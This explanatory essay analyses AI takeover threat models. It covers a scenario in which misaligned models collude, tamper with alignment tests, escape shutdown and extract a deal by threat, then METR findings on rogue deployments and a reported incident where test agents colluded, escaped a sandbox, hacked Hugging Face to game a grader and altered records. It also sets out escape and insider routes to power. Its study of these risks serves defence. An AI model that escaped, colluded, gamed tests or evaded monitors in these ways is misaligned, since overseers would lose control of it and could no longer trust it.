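DeepCent asks its own model, Deep-1, to study the stolen weights. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and it and Agent-4 agree to cooperate. They spread hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves through DeepCent's research operation, arranged so that each AI depends on the other. Agent-4 gets a large company's hardware without buying any, and Deep-1 gets Agent-4's knowledge of AI research.

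In the United States, a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's researchers suspect Agent-4. The government has Agent-4 and Elara-3, the best model from the rival company Elaris Labs, test each other's alignment. Elara-3 is aligned, but Agent-4 has tampered with the evidence, so human experts find the results unclear. The president still orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down and later transfers most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris.

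DeepCent also decides to stop running Agent-4, though it keeps an improved version of its own model, now called Deep-2. Just before the shutdown is complete, Agent-4 escapes to a few small data centres and cryptocurrency-mining farms. It soon publishes its weights and offers help to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Brazil and India, start using it. They provide data centres, and some eventually put it in charge of weapons. The United States tries to compete by offering 15% of its AI compute to countries that accept inspections.

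By the end of 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2 think they have only a 10% chance of taking over, and Elara-3 is about to leave them behind. They offer a deal in which Deep-2 gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the last quarter for the United States and its allies. Humans keep Earth. The three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal under cover of an arms-control treaty. For the first few months, the treaty requires governments to shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute. Humanity survives and becomes very rich, but it permanently loses three-quarters of space.

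Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably have lost a war, so resources alone cannot explain their share. If humans cared only about their average share of space, a 90% chance of keeping all of it would be worth far more than a guaranteed quarter. The deal makes sense if people care much more about surviving than about owning distant galaxies, or if even a victory would kill a great many of them. As people who think some goals allow special strategies would expect, the misaligned AIs gain from a threat that humans and Elara-3 would not want to make, although they need armies and data centres to make it credible.

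### Where the scenario relies on assumptions

Agent-4 and Deep-1 become allies only because Deep-1 is also misaligned and would rather work with Agent-4 than betray it. If Deep-1 had told DeepCent's staff what Agent-4 was planning, Agent-4 would have been trapped in a Chinese data centre.

Agent-4 has also "perfected the art" of keeping its goals when people try to retrain it, so it can give away its weights regardless of who will use them. If a government could retrain Agent-4, publishing the weights would give Agent-4's opponents an equally capable AI. More than a dozen governments also have to trust a model that the United States has publicly called probably misaligned.

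Humans also get several lucky breaks. Elara-3 really is aligned, partly because the scenario's author is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. American inspectors can recognise Agent-4 when it runs on other countries' servers, though the author considers this very uncertain. Four deaths caused by an AI in a hospital help prepare the public and the government to act. One reader thought people would soon forget such an accident, and that it might take about 10,000 deaths to change policy.

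The ending requires the AIs to build an enforcer that none of them can secretly corrupt. The author thinks the deal could plausibly have collapsed, leading to a world war and an attempted takeover. He chose to have the deal hold largely because that version was easier to work out. Kokotajlo, who helped with the scenario, finds the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, but says similar things happen quite often in the group's war games. He adds that the United States might have kept racing and won everything.

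The scenario therefore does not measure how likely such an ending is. Its explanation of why Agent-4 avoids escaping is more convincing, because it relies on an existing difference in resources.

### What METR concluded about AI companies

In spring 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a "minimal rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing.

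The motive was to succeed at a task, not to rule the world. 80,000 Hours explains that companies train their models to pursue success aggressively and often limit how much compute a task may use. An agent that is about to run out of compute can improve its chances of success by taking more. METR had already found that agents often cheat on hard tasks, so taking extra compute would be a small step further.

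The agents' skill was uneven. They could obtain about as much compute as the employee they worked for could, and hide it from someone who wasn't looking carefully. But they would have had to get many things right in a row to stay hidden during a serious investigation, and they made obvious mistakes. The tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic thought that a rogue Claude would be caught within days, or weeks at most. In a separate test, Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in four attempts.

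At Anthropic, the tester found that an agent might be able to run about one copy of a leading model unnoticed, using only the company's compute. One copy would use a tiny part of the company's capacity, but an escaped AI might have to pay more than $1 million a year to rent the hardware for a large model.

METR's conclusion was about starting a small operation, and METR did not claim that such an operation could lead to a catastrophe at the time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but thought that those models might already have passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

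### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone in a sealed environment, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The research model did most of the work.

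OpenAI let two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigate on its premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part, though many may never have found the messages.

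#### Motive

The agents were trying to pass their tests, some of which were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues found that they had worked out a way to produce the correct answer to any task within hours. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked, because they believed it would disqualify answers found by cheating.

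The agents also helped one another when they had nothing to gain. Some took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that she had not expected this. Their cooperation is evidence against the hope that copies will compete whenever each has its own task. OpenAI suggests that the agents may have acted out of habit rather than loyalty, since it trains its models to work together through an official tool and they may have kept doing so where nobody had allowed it.

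Of the 533 agents that exchanged messages during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some groups of agents came into conflict, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. The agents all came from one developer and faced similar problems, so the incident is much weaker evidence about models from rival companies.

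#### Skill

Working as a group, the agents found previously unknown weaknesses, ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and made progress that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have made. OpenAI calls this the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents.

Their judgement was much worse than their hacking. The grader did not check for cheating the way they believed, so the elaborate attack was based on a mistake. They also tampered with some records of their work, but in the cases the investigators saw, they were trying to fool the grader, not people.

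OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after the agents began using the new message system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool had already detected similar activity on 27 June, and that the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. The delay was not due to skilful hiding by the agents, and a future group that did try to deceive people might take much longer to find.

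#### Compute

OpenAI supplied the agents' computing power, so they did not have to earn money or find chips, as an escaped AI would. OpenAI had given some of them far more time to think than its customers can buy, and agents with more time were more likely to join the message system. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios. That access would be more useful than a few servers at Hugging Face to an AI that wanted to control its developer.

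#### How serious it was

Cotra feels the incident is more than halfway from the typical cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company within six months of her August essay. The agents could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect the operation. As the company handed more of its work to AI, they might come to control the development of every later model. They could then seize power if governments and armies depended on those models.

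Each of these steps would need more foresight than the agents showed in July. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that words like "rogue" make software sound human and hide other important issues. The objection is reasonable when people are guessing at motives, but Hugging Face had to deal with the same break-in whether the agents were rebelling or trying too hard to pass a test.

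OpenAI argues that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented most of the behaviour. It repeated the tests with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring for customers, but companies often run research models without those safeguards. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

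### Four routes to power

An AI could get the resources for a takeover in four main ways. The three views of where its power comes from disagree about how likely each route is:

| Route | Source of the resources | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | Theft, crime, business or outside allies | Some goals allow very profitable threats or crimes, or intelligence outweighs resources | Influence follows resources |
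| Action inside the developer | The developer's own hardware, staff and research | Influence follows resources, and the AI can use the developer's | The developer can notice the AI and switch it off |
| Gradual handover | Businesses and governments give the AI work and authority | Influence follows resources, and people keep handing them over | One AI gets so far ahead that it has no reason to wait |
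| Sudden lead in intelligence | A breakthrough that makes existing resources matter less | Intelligence outweighs resources | Progress depends on slow experiments and large amounts of hardware |

If influence depends on resources, an escaped AI is in a weak position, but an AI inside its developer may be in a very strong one. Suppose a developer has the equivalent of 2 million H100 chips. An AI that secretly took 1% of them would have 20,000, more than an escaped AI could rent with the criminal income METR estimates. It might not need to take chips at all. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development, and a misaligned AI in that position could try to give its successors the goals it wanted while appearing to do its job.

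People who think some goals allow special strategies have more reason to worry about escape, because a misaligned AI in hiding could use threats and crimes that an aligned AI would reject. A misaligned AI still inside its developer could use them too, and would also have the developer's trust. The AI Futures scenario combines insider access with escape when Agent-4 uses its position in OpenBrain's security to arrange its own theft.

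Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* describes the gradual route. AIs become very good at meeting measurable targets, such as higher profits or less reported crime, so people rely on them for more decisions. Some AIs may also learn to seek influence, and behave well as long as that gains them more. A war or other crisis could then cause many AIs to fail at once, when people can no longer manage without them. Cold Takes compares this last stage to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks and wait until they can all rise together. A misaligned AI would not need a large lead in intelligence or compute, because its owners would have given it the resources.

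The fourth route needs the least human help after the breakthrough. But most AI research experiments run on large developers' hardware, so a sudden lead is most likely to appear inside one of those developers. An AI with such a lead might still escape to avoid being switched off, but by then it would already have used its developer's resources to get ahead.

### Precautions

Developers can make escape harder by protecting their models' weights, and data-centre companies can check who is renting large numbers of chips. As of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each required two people to approve access to the weights, according to 80,000 Hours. Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule.

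These measures do little against an AI that stays inside. A company needs to know what its chips are running and to limit what each agent can reach. It also needs staff who will stop valuable work when an alarm goes off. OpenAI had a warning in June and let the test continue. Using another company's model as a monitor would make collusion less likely, but 80,000 Hours notes that permission to do this is hard to get. A company might also worry about letting a competitor's model read its secrets.

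Outsiders can look for problems that a developer would prefer to ignore. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine serious incidents and investigate whether copies of a model colluded, whether particular training encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months.

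Protection against a gradual handover depends more on the AIs' users. A hospital or an army that can switch to a different AI, or work for a while without one, is less likely to be helpless when its usual model fails. If the main danger is instead an AI's large lead in intelligence, such backups may come too late, and developers would have to test for misalignment before making each new model much more capable.

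Some precautions against one route make another easier. Using several independent models reduces the risk that all of them fail together, but makes it more likely that at least one is misaligned. Diversity is safest where defence is easy enough for the aligned majority to contain a single bad model. Limiting the number of AIs that people run can also increase the risk if it leaves a lot of hardware available for rent, because one escaped AI could fill the spare chips with copies of itself. Karnofsky quotes Carl Shulman's description of this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". To avoid it, governments would have to control access to the chips as well as the number of AIs.
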